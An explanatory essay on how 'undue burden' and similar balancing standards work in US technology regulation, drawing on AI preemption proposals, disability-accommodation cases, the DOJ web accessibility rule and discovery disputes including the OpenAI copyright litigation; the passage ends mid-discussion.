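# How "Undue Burden" and Similar Balancing Standards Are Applied in Technology Regulation

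## What a balancing standard leaves open

A balancing test is a way of deciding a legal case by weighing one thing against another, such as the cost of a safety measure against the harm it prevents. Legislatures often express such a test in one adjective, forbidding a burden that is "undue" or a practice that is "unfair", and leave judges and officials to decide how much is too much. American law applies such tests to technology in fields including disability law, the exchange of evidence before trial, consumer protection and White House review of federal regulations.

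In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House recommended that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" in favour of a single national standard. It did not define "undue" or explain how to measure a burden. It named some kinds of state law that should survive and some that should not, but a judge considering any law in between would have only the word "undue" as a guide.

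*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, traces the power to preempt state law, or displace it with federal law, to the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress preempts state law expressly when it writes this into a statute. It preempts by implication when federal regulation fills a whole field, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform rules for companies that sell nationwide, and they trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value the states' freedom to try different policies and voters' greater control over state governments.

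Preemption clauses commonly contain phrases such as "related to" or "in addition to, or different than", which mostly require a judge to consider a state law's subject or how it differs from federal law. "Undue" requires the judge to consider how heavy a burden the state law imposes, which is harder to determine from the law's text.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, set by the legislature before anyone drives. If the law instead requires drivers to go at a "reasonable speed," it sets a standard, and a police officer or court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable for that road in that weather.

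*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares rules and standards by their costs. A rule typically costs more to create, because somebody has to investigate the question in advance. A standard typically costs more to use, because people have to interpret it before acting and courts have to interpret it again when judging what they did. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a legislature would spend $500,000 to work out a good rule or $100,000 to enact a standard, and each company would then pay $200 for legal advice under the rule or $5,000 under the standard. The rule costs $400,000 more at the start but saves $4,800 per company, so it is cheaper overall if at least 84 companies need advice.

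Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Under a standard, they have to guess what a court will later decide, so a cautious company may do more than the legislature wanted and a bold one may do less.

The case for standards is that they can fit individual circumstances better than rules. A speed limit of 65 is too low for an empty, dry road and too high in fog, so lawyers call it both overinclusive and underinclusive. A standard also needs no amendment when circumstances change, which matters where technology moves faster than a legislature can revise its statutes. People often confuse the choice between rules and standards with the question of how detailed a law is, but Kaplow separated the two. A rule can be detailed, with separate limits for rain, lorries and school hours, and a standard can be simple. Some complaints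 that rules are crude therefore apply only to simple rules.

Members of Congress have also drafted AI preemption in a form closer to a rule. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, described a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would preempt state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years but leave alone state laws on the use of AI systems after release. A judge would still have to classify each state law, and lawyers would dispute borderline cases, but the judge would not have to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

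### Five questions about one small law

Anyone who applies a balancing test has to answer five questions, whether or not the legislature has answered them already:

1. Whose burden counts?
2. What does the burden go on the scale against? (This is the comparator.)
3. How lopsided must the balance be?
4. Who must prove it, and with what evidence?
5. Who decides, and who reviews the decision?

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the answers. Suppose a state requires every company offering a chatbot to its residents to keep safety logs for a year, so that investigators can reconstruct events when a user comes to harm. The logs record each conversation that the company's filters flagged as dangerous and what the company did next. For a small startup, running the logging system costs $60,000 a year and each month of retention adds $5,000, so a full year of logs costs $120,000. The startup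 already keeps logs for three months for its own engineers, at a cost of $75,000.

The law therefore adds $45,000. That figure depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without the law. If the startup would otherwise have kept no logs, the law would cost it the whole $120,000.

The standard leaves open whose burden counts. With revenue of $300,000, the startup would spend 15 per cent of its income on the extra nine months of storage. A company with revenue of $3 billion would pay a hundred times as much because it has far more conversations to store, but that would be only 0.15 per cent of its income. A judge might look only at the company that sued, at the typical company, or at the whole industry, where four hundred startups of this size would pay $18 million in total. Users would also bear a burden, because their most sensitive conversations would stay on a server for longer.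 If other states choose different periods and formats, companies would also have to pay to comply with the differences, and the standard leaves open whether to count that cost against this law, since no single state's law causes it alone.

Total cost is the cost of the whole undertaking. Marginal cost is what one further step adds, here the $5,000 for each additional month. Benefits can also be measured in total or at the margin. Suppose investigators need the startup's logs for 100 complaints a year. Seventy arrive within three months of the conversation, 25 in the next three months, and five in the six months after that.

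| What the judge counts | Cost | Complaints served | Cost per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year of logs | $120,000 | 100 | $1,200 |
| What the law adds to three months of logs | $45,000 | 30 | $1,500 |
| The last six months only | $30,000 | 5 | $6,000 |

The state's lawyer would cite the $1,200 and the startup's lawyer the $6,000, and both figures are correct. If the choice is between this law and no law, the middle row is the relevant one. If the state could have chosen six months instead, the bottom row matters more, because it isolates the part of the burden that produces very little benefit.

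Whether the $45,000 cost is an undue burden depends on what a judge compares it with. It is heavy relative to the startup's resources, and it would look absurd as the price of one piece of evidence in a $20,000 lawsuit. It might be a bargain relative to the injury avoided, if the logs helped the company find and fix faults that would have cost its users $60,000. A judge who counted all the benefits to society would add whatever other companies and researchers learned from the investigations, and would subtract the loss of privacy.

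A balancing standard can leave open how far a burden must exceed the benefit to be undue. Suppose the best estimates are $45,000 for the burden and $40,000 for the benefit. The law fails if any excess makes a burden undue, but it stands if the burden must be clearly excessive. Nobody could estimate either figure to within $5,000, so the choice between these two tests would decide the case.

### Who must prove it

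Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. Both are separate from the burden that a law imposes on a company. According to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a plaintiff who has the burden loses if nobody introduces any evidence. If neither side can show what a year of logs is worth, the court upholds the law if the startup has the burden and strikes it down if the state has it.

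The Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) concerned only the burden of persuasion. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district had offered their son, who had learning disabilities, an inadequate education plan, so they enrolled him in a private school and sought reimbursement. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court put the burden on the district, the judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

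The Supreme Court sided with the district, reasoning that the party seeking relief normally bears the burden of persuasion when Congress has not specified who does. The justices added that very few cases would end in an exact tie, so the burden would rarely decide the outcome. But they were writing about schooling, where both sides can examine the child and the plan. Ties would probably be more common in disputes over the value of logs that no investigator has yet opened.

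*Understanding Evidence (2018)*, a textbook, groups the reasons to depart from the default as policy, possession of evidence, and probabilities. In the chatbot case, each side possesses some of the evidence. The startup knows what storage costs it, and the state knows why it chose twelve months and how often its investigators have needed old records. Under an established principle of fairness, a party should not have to prove facts that only its opponent knows. The Supreme Court in *Schaffer* refused to treat that principle as universal, partly because the parents had a right to see the school's records and to obtain an independent evaluation. To contest the startup's $45,000 figure, the state would want a similar right to see the startup's accounts.

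A balancing standard also leaves open how sure the judge must be. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor argued that its sales representatives were exempt from overtime pay. The distributor had the burden of proof, and the lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. That is the default in American civil cases, and the Court has departed from it only where a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases of drastic government action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship.

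The two decisions suggest that if Congress preempted "undue" burdens without addressing proof, the startup would have to show that the log law's burden was more likely than not undue. It would probably have the same burden of proof if it waited for the state to sue and raised preemption as a defence. Congress could change this with one sentence, which might matter more than any definition of "undue". A judge who is 60 per cent sure that the log law's burdens outweigh its benefits would rule for the startup under a preponderance standard, but against it if the statute required clear and convincing evidence.

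### Who decides

A federal judge could weigh the log law in a lawsuit, a federal agency could weigh it in a published finding, or Congress could name it in a statute. Judges see one company's evidence at a time, and judges in different states could reach opposite conclusions about identical laws until a higher court ruled. An agency can survey the whole industry, but its leadership changes with elections.

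How much that matters depends on how an appeals court reviews the agency's decision. If the court weighs the costs and benefits afresh, it effectively makes the decision itself. If it examines only whether the agency's answer was reasonable, an agency could find the log law unduly burdensome under one president and acceptable under the next, and both findings might survive. Timing also matters, because once the startup has built its system to store a year of logs, it has already borne most of the burden and a ruling in its favour recovers little.

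### How vague words gain content

Court decisions gradually give most balancing terms a more definite meaning. Once a court has upheld a ninety-day log-retention requirement and struck down a five-year one, lawyers can argue about where twelve months falls between them, though the line depends on which companies happened to sue. Courts can also carry over a term's meaning from older cases. Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has given some phrases in preemption clauses specific meanings that hold across different statutes. "Undue burden" already has a history in several fields, each of which compares the burden with something different, and a court reading the phrase in a new AI statute would have to choose which history to follow, if any.

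Agencies can publish guidance explaining how they will weigh costs and benefits. This lets companies learn an agency's approach before they act and costs less than a lawsuit, but the agency can rewrite the guidance.

Legislatures and courts also use presumptions, which are starting assumptions that hold until someone rebuts them. In preemption cases, federal courts presume that Congress did not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". This presumption would help a state defend its log law if the court applied it. The Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law. Lower courts have since disagreed about that.

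Congress could add a numerical threshold to the standard, for example by providing that a cost below 1 per cent of revenue is never undue. The $3 billion company, at 0.15 per cent, would know at once that it had no case, while the startup, at 15 per cent, could still try to make one. As is usual with rules, companies at 0.9 and 1.1 per cent would be treated differently for no good reason, and some companies would rearrange their accounts to get above the threshold.

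The most common way to define a balancing standard is probably to list factors, such as the size of the company, the cost of compliance, the usefulness of the logs and whether a cheaper alternative exists. Lawyers then know what evidence to collect, but not what happens when the company is small and the logs are useful, because the factors rarely come with weights. Congress wrote such a list for employers into the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and courts have had more than thirty years to supply the weights.

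## Undue burden in disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) treats a refusal to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled person as discrimination, but it excuses adjustments that would be too difficult or expensive. Under Title I, which covers employment, an employer need not make an accommodation (a change to the job or the workplace) that would cause "undue hardship", which the statute defines as "significant difficulty or expense". Under Title III, businesses open to the public, such as shops, hotels and cinemas, need not provide captions, interpreters or similar aids if doing so would be an "undue burden", which the Justice Department's regulations define in the same words. The regulations for state and local governments, under Title II, refer to "undue financial and administrative burdens", a phrase the Supreme Court had used in 1979 about an older disability law.

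For employers, the statute lists these factors:

- the nature and cost of the accommodation;
- the financial resources and staff numbers of the facility involved, and the effect on its expenses and operation;
- the financial resources and size of the whole company, including the number and type of its facilities;
- the type of business, including the structure of its workforce and how closely the facility is tied to the parent company.

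Apart from the cost of the accommodation, the factors all describe the employer, and none covers how much the worker would gain. The cost is weighed against the employer's resources, so the same expense can be undue for one employer and trivial for another. Suppose a blind cashier needs a $20,000 till that reads its screen aloud. That is 5 per cent of annual revenue for an independent bookshop that takes in $400,000, and 0.0005 per cent for a chain that takes in $4 billion. A branch of the chain that takes in $400,000 could not rely on its own budget alone, because a judge must also consider the parent company's resources, though the statute does not fix how much weight each should get.

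The Act also contains a lighter duty, under which existing businesses must remove physical barriers such as steps only where they can do so "without much difficulty or expense". Congress evidently thought "much" was a lower limit than "significant", but gave no figure for either.

### A sink in Wisconsin

Lori Vande Zande, who was paralysed from the waist down, did clerical work for the state of Wisconsin. While kitchenettes were being built in her building with sinks 36 inches high, she asked for the sinks to be 34 inches high so she could reach them from her wheelchair. Lowering the sink on her floor would have cost $150, and lowering all of them would have cost $2,000 or less. The state refused, and in *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Department of Administration* (1995), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled in its favor.

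Spending $150 would hardly have strained Wisconsin's finances, so the state's resources could not decide the case. Posner also compared the cost with the benefit to the worker. An employee had to show that an accommodation would work and that its cost was not out of proportion to its benefit. The employer could then show, on closer examination, that the cost was excessive relative to either the benefit or its own financial health. A struggling company could therefore refuse even an accommodation worth more than it cost. Vande Zande lost at the first stage because she could use the sink in a nearby bathroom, and Posner held that employers had no duty to spend "even modest amounts of money" to make working conditions identical.

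Sunstein (2007), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis without Analyzing Costs or Benefits*, accepted that judges could plausibly read the Act as requiring this comparison of costs and benefits. He also noted another reading, in which "reasonable" means only that the accommodation is effective and costs no more than necessary, and any weighing of costs is left to the undue hardship provision. His main complaint was that Posner called for a comparison but measured neither the costs nor the benefits. If the cost is very low and the benefit is real, it is hard to see why the cost would be disproportionate.

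Sunstein thought the analysis left out the daily humiliation of washing a coffee cup in the bathroom while colleagues used the kitchenette. That humiliation is hard to price. An economist might ask what Vande Zande would pay for a lower sink, or what she would accept to give up a right to one, and the second figure would probably be much larger. But a judge would not need a precise price, because the $150 cost of lowering the sink comes to 12 cents a day over five years of 250 working days.

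Vande Zande had also asked to work from home for eight weeks when pressure ulcers kept her at home. The state would not supply a desktop computer, but she still managed all but 16.5 hours of the work. She used sick leave for those hours and sought to have it restored, but Posner rejected that claim too.

### A classroom aide in New York

Seven months after that decision, the Second Circuit's *Borkowski v. Valley Central School District* (1995) adopted the same comparison of costs and benefits but divided the burden of proof differently. Kathleen Borkowski, a library teacher, had difficulty with memory and concentration after a serious head injury. Her school district denied her tenure, mainly because she could not control her classes, without considering whether a teacher's aide would have solved the problem. She sued under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which predates the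 ADA and imposes equivalent duties on federal agencies and recipients of federal money.

Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for the court, held that Borkowski had to persuade a jury that an aide would enable her to do the job. On cost, she only had to name a plausible accommodation whose costs did not, on their face, clearly exceed its benefits. He gave the example of a multi-million dollar modification for a single worker, which would fail this test at once. The district then had to persuade the jury that the aide was unreasonable or an undue hardship, two defenses that Calabresi thought amounted to the same thing in practice.

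Other appeals courts had allocated the burdens of production and persuasion differently. The D.C. Circuit required the employee to prove that the cost would be reasonable for a typical employer in the industry. The Second Circuit objected that employers know far more than employees about their own organisation and industry. It added that the D.C. Circuit's approach could excuse a rich employer from an expense merely because most of its competitors could not afford it. Courts in the South and West had placed more of the burden on the employer, requiring it to prove even that no effective accommodation existed.

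In *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), the Supreme Court adopted a division of the burden of proof close to Calabresi's. The employee must show that an accommodation seems reasonable on its face, and the employer must then show special circumstances that make it an undue hardship. If Vande Zande had needed only to point to a $150 sink and an obvious use for it, Wisconsin would probably have had to explain to a jury why the sink was too great a burden.

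Calabresi also concluded that an employer can show undue hardship without being on the brink of insolvency. Congress had rejected a proposal to define undue hardship as a threat to the employer's continued existence. He added that the limit for a public employer could not be everything it might raise in taxes. He left cases between trivial cost and ruin to the jury's common sense, and did not expect employers to analyse costs and benefits with mathematical precision.

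### Paper money

The best-documented calculation of an undue burden comes from a lawsuit over American banknotes. In 2002 the American Council of the Blind, an advocacy group, sued the Treasury under Section 504 because notes of every value are the same size and feel the same. To know whether a note is a $5 or a $20, a blind person has to trust the cashier, fold notes after a sighted person has identified them, or buy an electronic reader, which then cost $270.

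The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Council of the Blind v. Paulson* (2006) records the Treasury's estimates for each possible change. Judge James Robertson compared the cost of an embossed numeral with the $4.2 billion the Treasury had spent on producing currency over the previous ten years. The table makes the same comparison for the other options.

| Change to the notes | Initial cost | Added cost per year | Ten-year total | Share of $4.2 billion |
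|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perforation | $75 million | $9 million | $165 million | 3.9% |
| Foil feature | $51.5 million | $15 million | $201.5 million | 4.8% |
| Embossed numeral | $45.5 million | $16 million | $205.5 million | 4.9% |
| A different size for each value | over $200 million | $52 million | over $720 million | over 17% |

The Treasury's first estimates were much higher. It estimated that the initial investment would exceed its entire 2001 currency budget by $26 million to $101 million, and that annual expenses would rise by 65 to 79 per cent. Robertson found that it had apparently added together the costs of every change the Council proposed, when one change would suffice. The figures in the table may also be too high, because they include the $1 note, which the Council did not want to change and which makes up about half of all notes printed.

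Robertson did not count the $70 million to $90 million that the Treasury expected to spend on teaching the public worldwide about any new design. Including it would raise the cost of the embossed numeral to about 7 per cent of the ten-year budget. The omission matters only if the Treasury changed the notes outside a scheduled redesign, which would need a publicity campaign anyway.

The D.C. Circuit's *American Council of the Blind v. Paulson* (2008) affirmed Robertson's ruling two to one. The Treasury had to show that even the least burdensome effective change would be an undue burden, and it had not. Besides the Treasury's budget, the majority considered what the Treasury had chosen to spend on anti-counterfeiting redesigns: $34 million plus $31 million a year in 1996, and $113 million plus $25 million a year in 2004. Of 171 authorities that issued currency, only the United States printed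 every note in the same size and colour, and the majority thought this made the Treasury's case particularly hard to prove.

The two sides also disagreed about whose burden counted. Judge Raymond Randolph, dissenting, cited an estimate that adapting or replacing some seven million food and drink vending machines for notes of different sizes would cost $3.5 billion, nearly five times what the Treasury would spend on the change. The Treasury conceded that judges do not usually count costs to outsiders under Section 504. The majority assumed without deciding that such costs could be relevant, but found the evidence too thin. It was largely a survey of eight firms that seemed to be based on the $1 note changing too. The estimate also did not cover the cost of adapting machines to an embossed note of the same size.

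Neither court put a money value on the benefit. As a rough guide, the embossed numeral's $205.5 million cost over ten years comes to about $5.50 a year for each of the 3.7 million Americans who were visually impaired by a 1995 count, or about $100 a year for each of the 200,000 who had no sight at all. Blind people disagreed about what the change was worth. According to Toland (2010), in *Access to Paper Currency by Visually Impaired Individuals*, the National Federation of the Blind, the largest organisation of its kind, supported the Treasury, arguing that blind people already had meaningful access to money and that a redesign would not be worth its cost.

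In October 2008 Robertson ordered the Treasury to make each denomination accessible by the next time it approved a redesign of that bill. This kept the cost low, since the Treasury could add the new feature as part of a redesign, but it also let the Treasury control the timing. When the D.C. Circuit decided *American Council of the Blind v. Mnuchin* in 2017, the next redesigns were due between 2026 and 2038, eighteen to thirty years after the order. The appeals court told the trial judge to give better reasons for refusing to set an earlier deadline.

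### The same words in religious accommodation

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless this would cause "undue hardship", which the statute does not define. In *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that an employer need not bear more than a "de minimis" (trivial) cost, and lower courts used this as the test for the next 46 years. When Congress drafted the ADA, its committees explained that they were defining undue hardship as "significant difficulty or expense" partly to avoid the *Hardison* standard.

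Gerald Groff, a Christian mail carrier in rural Pennsylvania, would not work on Sundays. After the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels on Sundays, it disciplined him for missing shifts, and he resigned. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the "de minimis" reading. An employer must now show a burden that is "substantial in the overall context of an employer's business", and cannot count other workers' hostility to religion toward that burden. The Court declined to adopt the ADA's definition or the decades of decisions applying it, and sent the case back to the lower courts to reconsider.

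Suppose that paying someone else to cover Sundays costs $3,000 a year. Before *Groff*, almost any employer could have called that cost an undue hardship. After *Groff*, with the text of Title VII unchanged, the Postal Service could not plausibly do so, but a shop with five employees might.

### Websites and apps

The largest recent use of undue burden in technology regulation is the Justice Department's 2024 rule on the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments. The rule adopts a technical standard, WCAG 2.1 Level AA, which covers features such as captions, text descriptions of images and colour contrast. It also applies to content that contractors supply.

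The Department estimated that compliance would cost $16.9 billion in the first year and $2.0 billion in each later year, with small governments paying a little over half. It justified the rule as a whole by comparing those costs with the benefits to society. A town or university that wants to be excused must meet a different test, which compares the cost with its own resources.

To claim an undue burden, the head of the public body or a deputy must consider all the resources available for the programme and give the reasons in writing. Suppose a library district with a budget of $400,000 has 500 hours of recorded classes online, which would cost $100 an hour to caption, or $50,000 in total. The director could not claim an undue burden just because this exceeds the website budget. The director must compare the cost with all the resources available for running the classes, and if the burden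 is still undue, the library must caption what it can afford. The director must also do this analysis before anyone sues.

Governments serving 50,000 people or more were due to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved their deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special district governments now have until 26 April 2028. The Department wrote that it had overestimated the staff and technology governments would have, and that generative AI still could not reliably repair inaccessible content at scale.

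A disability organisation argued that the undue burden defence already protected any government that could not comply. The Department answered that a government might have to pay for a lawsuit before winning on that defence, and that even preparing the written analysis would take money and staff away from fixing websites. On this view, applying the balancing test is itself costly, and a later deadline for everyone avoids that cost. But a later deadline also relieves governments that could easily have paid to comply on time.

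The evidence for the delay came mostly from the bodies that would have to pay, including a survey of 60 members of a school association. The Department of Justice estimated the savings at $2.8 billion over ten years. According to its table, about $1.0 billion comes from paying the start-up cost a year later and $1.7 billion from having one year fewer of running costs within the ten-year window. Disabled residents lose a year of accessible services, and the Department said it could not quantify that loss.

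The rule may yet change. In June, the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reported that the Department was exploring ways to lower the cost of compliance. In November, Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, still treated the extended deadline as operative and tight. Meanwhile, governments remain bound by the ADA's general duty of accessibility.

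### The lectures Berkeley withdrew

In August 2016, after a complaint from two employees of Gallaudet University, which educates deaf students, the Justice Department found that the University of California, Berkeley had violated Title II. Much of Berkeley's free online teaching material was inaccessible, often because videos had no captions or poor ones. The Department concluded that Berkeley had not shown that fixing this would be an undue burden. In March 2017 Berkeley announced that it would restrict more than 20,000 previously public video and audio recordings to people with a university login.

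The undue burden test could hardly have excused Berkeley from captioning the recordings. If each recording lasted an hour and captions cost $100 an hour, the bill would have been about $2 million, or 0.1 per cent of a $2 billion budget. But Berkeley earned little or nothing from outside viewers and could avoid the bill by taking the recordings down, so it had little financial reason to pay. Hearing viewers around the world lost most from the removal. They were neither paying for the captions nor asking for them, so their loss did not enter the comparison between Berkeley's costs and its resources. The test left out the owners of the vending machines in the same way.

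It is less clear how much of the loss to attribute to the ADA, and the answer depends on how one measures products that a rule has removed. The Department had not ordered Berkeley to take anything down. Berkeley had already stopped posting new lectures publicly in 2015 to save money, and when it removed the recordings in 2017, it also cited protecting instructors' work from people reusing it for profit. Volunteers copied the recordings before Berkeley removed them, and deaf viewers had never been able to use many of them. In 2022 Berkeley agreed in a court settlement to make its existing and future free online courses and videos accessible.

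## Undue burden in discovery

During discovery, the stage before a civil trial in a US federal court, each side can require the other to hand over documents, data and testimony that bear on the dispute. The side that receives a request normally pays to answer it, so a request that takes a lawyer an hour to write can cost the other side millions of dollars. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore let a judge protect people from "undue burden or expense". To decide whether a burden is undue, the judge mainly compares it with the likely value of the evidence to that one lawsuit.

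### Proportionality

Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of material that is relevant to a claim or defence, is not privileged (as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer are), and is "proportional to the needs of the case". Since December 2015 it has listed six considerations:

- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount of money in dispute;
- each side's access to the relevant information;
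- each side's resources;
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues;
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

A party's resources, which dominate the undue hardship test in disability law, are only one of the six proportionality factors in discovery. According to the drafters' notes in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a party's wealth does not justify unlimited requests. Under the notes, the side seeking evidence should explain how it bears on the issues, and the objecting side should supply the facts about cost, since it may be the only one that has them.

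Thomson Reuters' *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* (2022) sets out a further protection for electronic data. A party need not search sources that it identifies as "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". If the other side challenges this claim, the party must prove it. Even then, the judge can order the search for good cause and attach conditions.

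A judge can reduce the burden of a discovery request without refusing it, by narrowing it to fewer people, shorter periods or agreed search terms, ordering a search of a small sample first, or making the requesting party pay some of the cost.

### Zubulake's emails

Laura Zubulake, an equities trader who earned about $650,000 a year at the bank UBS, sued it for sex discrimination and retaliation after it fired her. She asked for all emails about her to or from five colleagues. UBS produced about 100 pages of email and insisted there were no more, though Zubulake had about 450 pages. Many of the missing emails existed only on backup tapes, each of which took about five days to restore. UBS estimated that restoring them would cost $175,000, excluding lawyers' time, and wanted Zubulake to pay.

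In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (2003), Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal trial court in Manhattan first separated data by how hard it was to reach. She ordered UBS to pay for searching its active servers and optical disks, which staff could search by keyword. She would consider shifting costs to Zubulake only for the backup tapes, which had to be restored before anyone could search them.

Other courts had decided such disputes with an eight-factor test, and in every reported case they had made the requesting side pay. Scheindlin thought this happened partly because judges assumed backup tapes held little of value unless the plaintiff could show otherwise, which was nearly impossible before anyone had read them. She revised the factors and ordered UBS to restore five tapes chosen by Zubulake, and then submit a sworn account of the results, time and cost.

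Zubulake picked her supervisor's mailbox for May to September 2001, the months leading up to her dismissal. The five tapes yielded 8,344 emails, of which 1,541 contained her name or initials and about 600 were relevant to her request. In one, the supervisor suggested to an employee how to word a complaint about Zubulake, and hours later the employee sent him the complaint in the same words. The supervisor had denied under oath that he solicited the complaint. He had apparently deleted the email, and it survived only on tape.

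By then, UBS had found that only 77 tapes, not 94, held relevant data, which left 72 to restore. Scheindlin used the sample to project the cost of restoring them.

| | Five sampled tapes | Remaining 72 tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring and searching | $11,524.63 | $165,954.67 |
| Review by lawyers and paralegals | $7,478.80 | $107,694.72 |
| Total | $19,003.43 | $273,649.39 |

In her third opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, Judge Shira Scheindlin applied seven factors, in roughly descending order of weight, to decide whether to shift some of UBS's discovery costs to Zubulake. UBS had to prove that the shift was justified.

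| Factor | Finding | Shift costs to Zubulake? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request aimed at relevant information? | Yes, though no email was direct evidence of discrimination | No |
| Is the information available elsewhere? | Hundreds of the emails existed only on tape | No, but only slightly |
| Cost compared with the amount in dispute | $165,955, against damages of up to $1.3 million (UBS's estimate) or $19.2 million (hers) | No |
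| Cost compared with each side's resources | UBS had made about $716 million in one quarter; she had been unemployed for almost two years | No |
| Who can control the cost? | Neither side, once UBS had chosen a vendor | Neutral |
| Importance of the issues | Discrimination is a serious but common claim | Neutral |
| Who gains from the evidence? | Mostly Zubulake | Yes |

Scheindlin made Zubulake pay 25 per cent of the cost of restoring and searching the tapes, because the search might still find nothing decisive. She described the exact share as a matter of judgment and fairness rather than a mathematical result of the factors. UBS had to pay for all the review, since it had chosen a lawyer who charged $410 an hour. On the projected figures, Zubulake would pay about $41,500 and UBS about $232,000.

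Before the sample was tested, UBS had at one stage put the cost of producing the emails at about $300,000, and Zubulake could only assert that the tapes held important evidence. The sample showed that, on average, a tape cost about $2,300 to restore and search and held about 120 relevant emails. Including review, the cost was about $32 for each relevant email, or $280 for each of the 68 that Zubulake considered highly relevant.

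But Zubulake chose the tapes she expected to hold the most relevant emails rather than a random sample, so the other 72 probably held less per tape, although Scheindlin presumed that the 68 emails were reasonably representative. A sample chosen this way is most informative when it finds nothing, because there is then little reason to search the other tapes. A random sample gives a better estimate of the total but can easily miss a single decisive email.

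### What a claim of burden must contain

A lawyer who objects that a request is "unduly burdensome" without explaining why will usually lose. The other side cannot check the claim, and the judge has nothing to weigh against the value of the evidence. According to the law firm Finnegan, courts have looked for details such as how long compliance would take, how many sources the party would have to consult and how many documents might be relevant. Without adequate proof, courts often enforced the request.

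An adequate declaration, a written statement under oath, breaks the burden into quantities and prices. UBS's vendor charged for 37.5 hours of work at $245 an hour, 101.5 hours of computer time at $18.50 an hour and a 5 per cent overhead fee on the labour. A lawyer then spent 11.3 hours reviewing emails at $410 an hour, and paralegals spent 16.74 hours at $170 an hour. This breakdown let Scheindlin question individual items. She cited a case in which restoration had cost $93 an hour and others in which courts had treated $75 an hour as normal for paralegals.

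In the more recent copyright suits against OpenAI, the company asked the *New York Times* to hand over logs of its staff's use of AI. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) recounts the newspaper's argument that it would have to review more than 80,000 entries. The court estimated that the work would take more than 1,300 hours and that checking the entries for privileged material would cost more than $1 million. Those figures imply about a minute per entry and about $770 an hour, a rate a judge can compare with what large law firms charge. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the request in 2025, finding that the logs were not relevant to the central issue and that producing them would be disproportionate even if they were.

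### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The *Times* and other publishers wanted OpenAI's logs for the opposite purpose, to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) traces how a dozen such suits, by authors as well as publishers, came before District Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Stein has not yet ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, meaning use that the law permits without a licence.

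The publishers first requested logs related to their content in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search them, because it compresses old conversations and would have to decompress billions to find those that mentioned a newspaper. A year later, the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers asked Wang to order 120 million but later accepted OpenAI's figure. They chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began retrieving them and removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

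The table gives a rough calculation of what the larger samples would have added. The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The table uses the lower estimate and assumes random sampling. The margin is the range within which the measured rate would fall about 95 per cent of the time.

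| Sample | Relevant conversations expected | Margin around the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% |

The largest sample would have exposed 70 times as many conversations to reduce the margin of error from 14 to 2 per cent. That extra precision would hardly matter to a court deciding whether copying was common or rare, though a larger sample would also contain more individual examples of copying.

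In October 2025 the publishers wanted OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for passages of identical words and other search terms, and to produce only the matches. It would describe the rest with classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic without revealing their contents.

By this stage most of OpenAI's objections concerned its users' privacy. OpenAI (2025) argued that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT for personal matters and that those in the sample had no chance to object. Removing names would not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private, and it might not hide who the person was. After America Online released 650,000 users' search queries without names in 2006, *Times* reporters identified one of the users. OpenAI also asked why Wang had protected private material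 in the newspaper's own logs but not in strangers' conversations.

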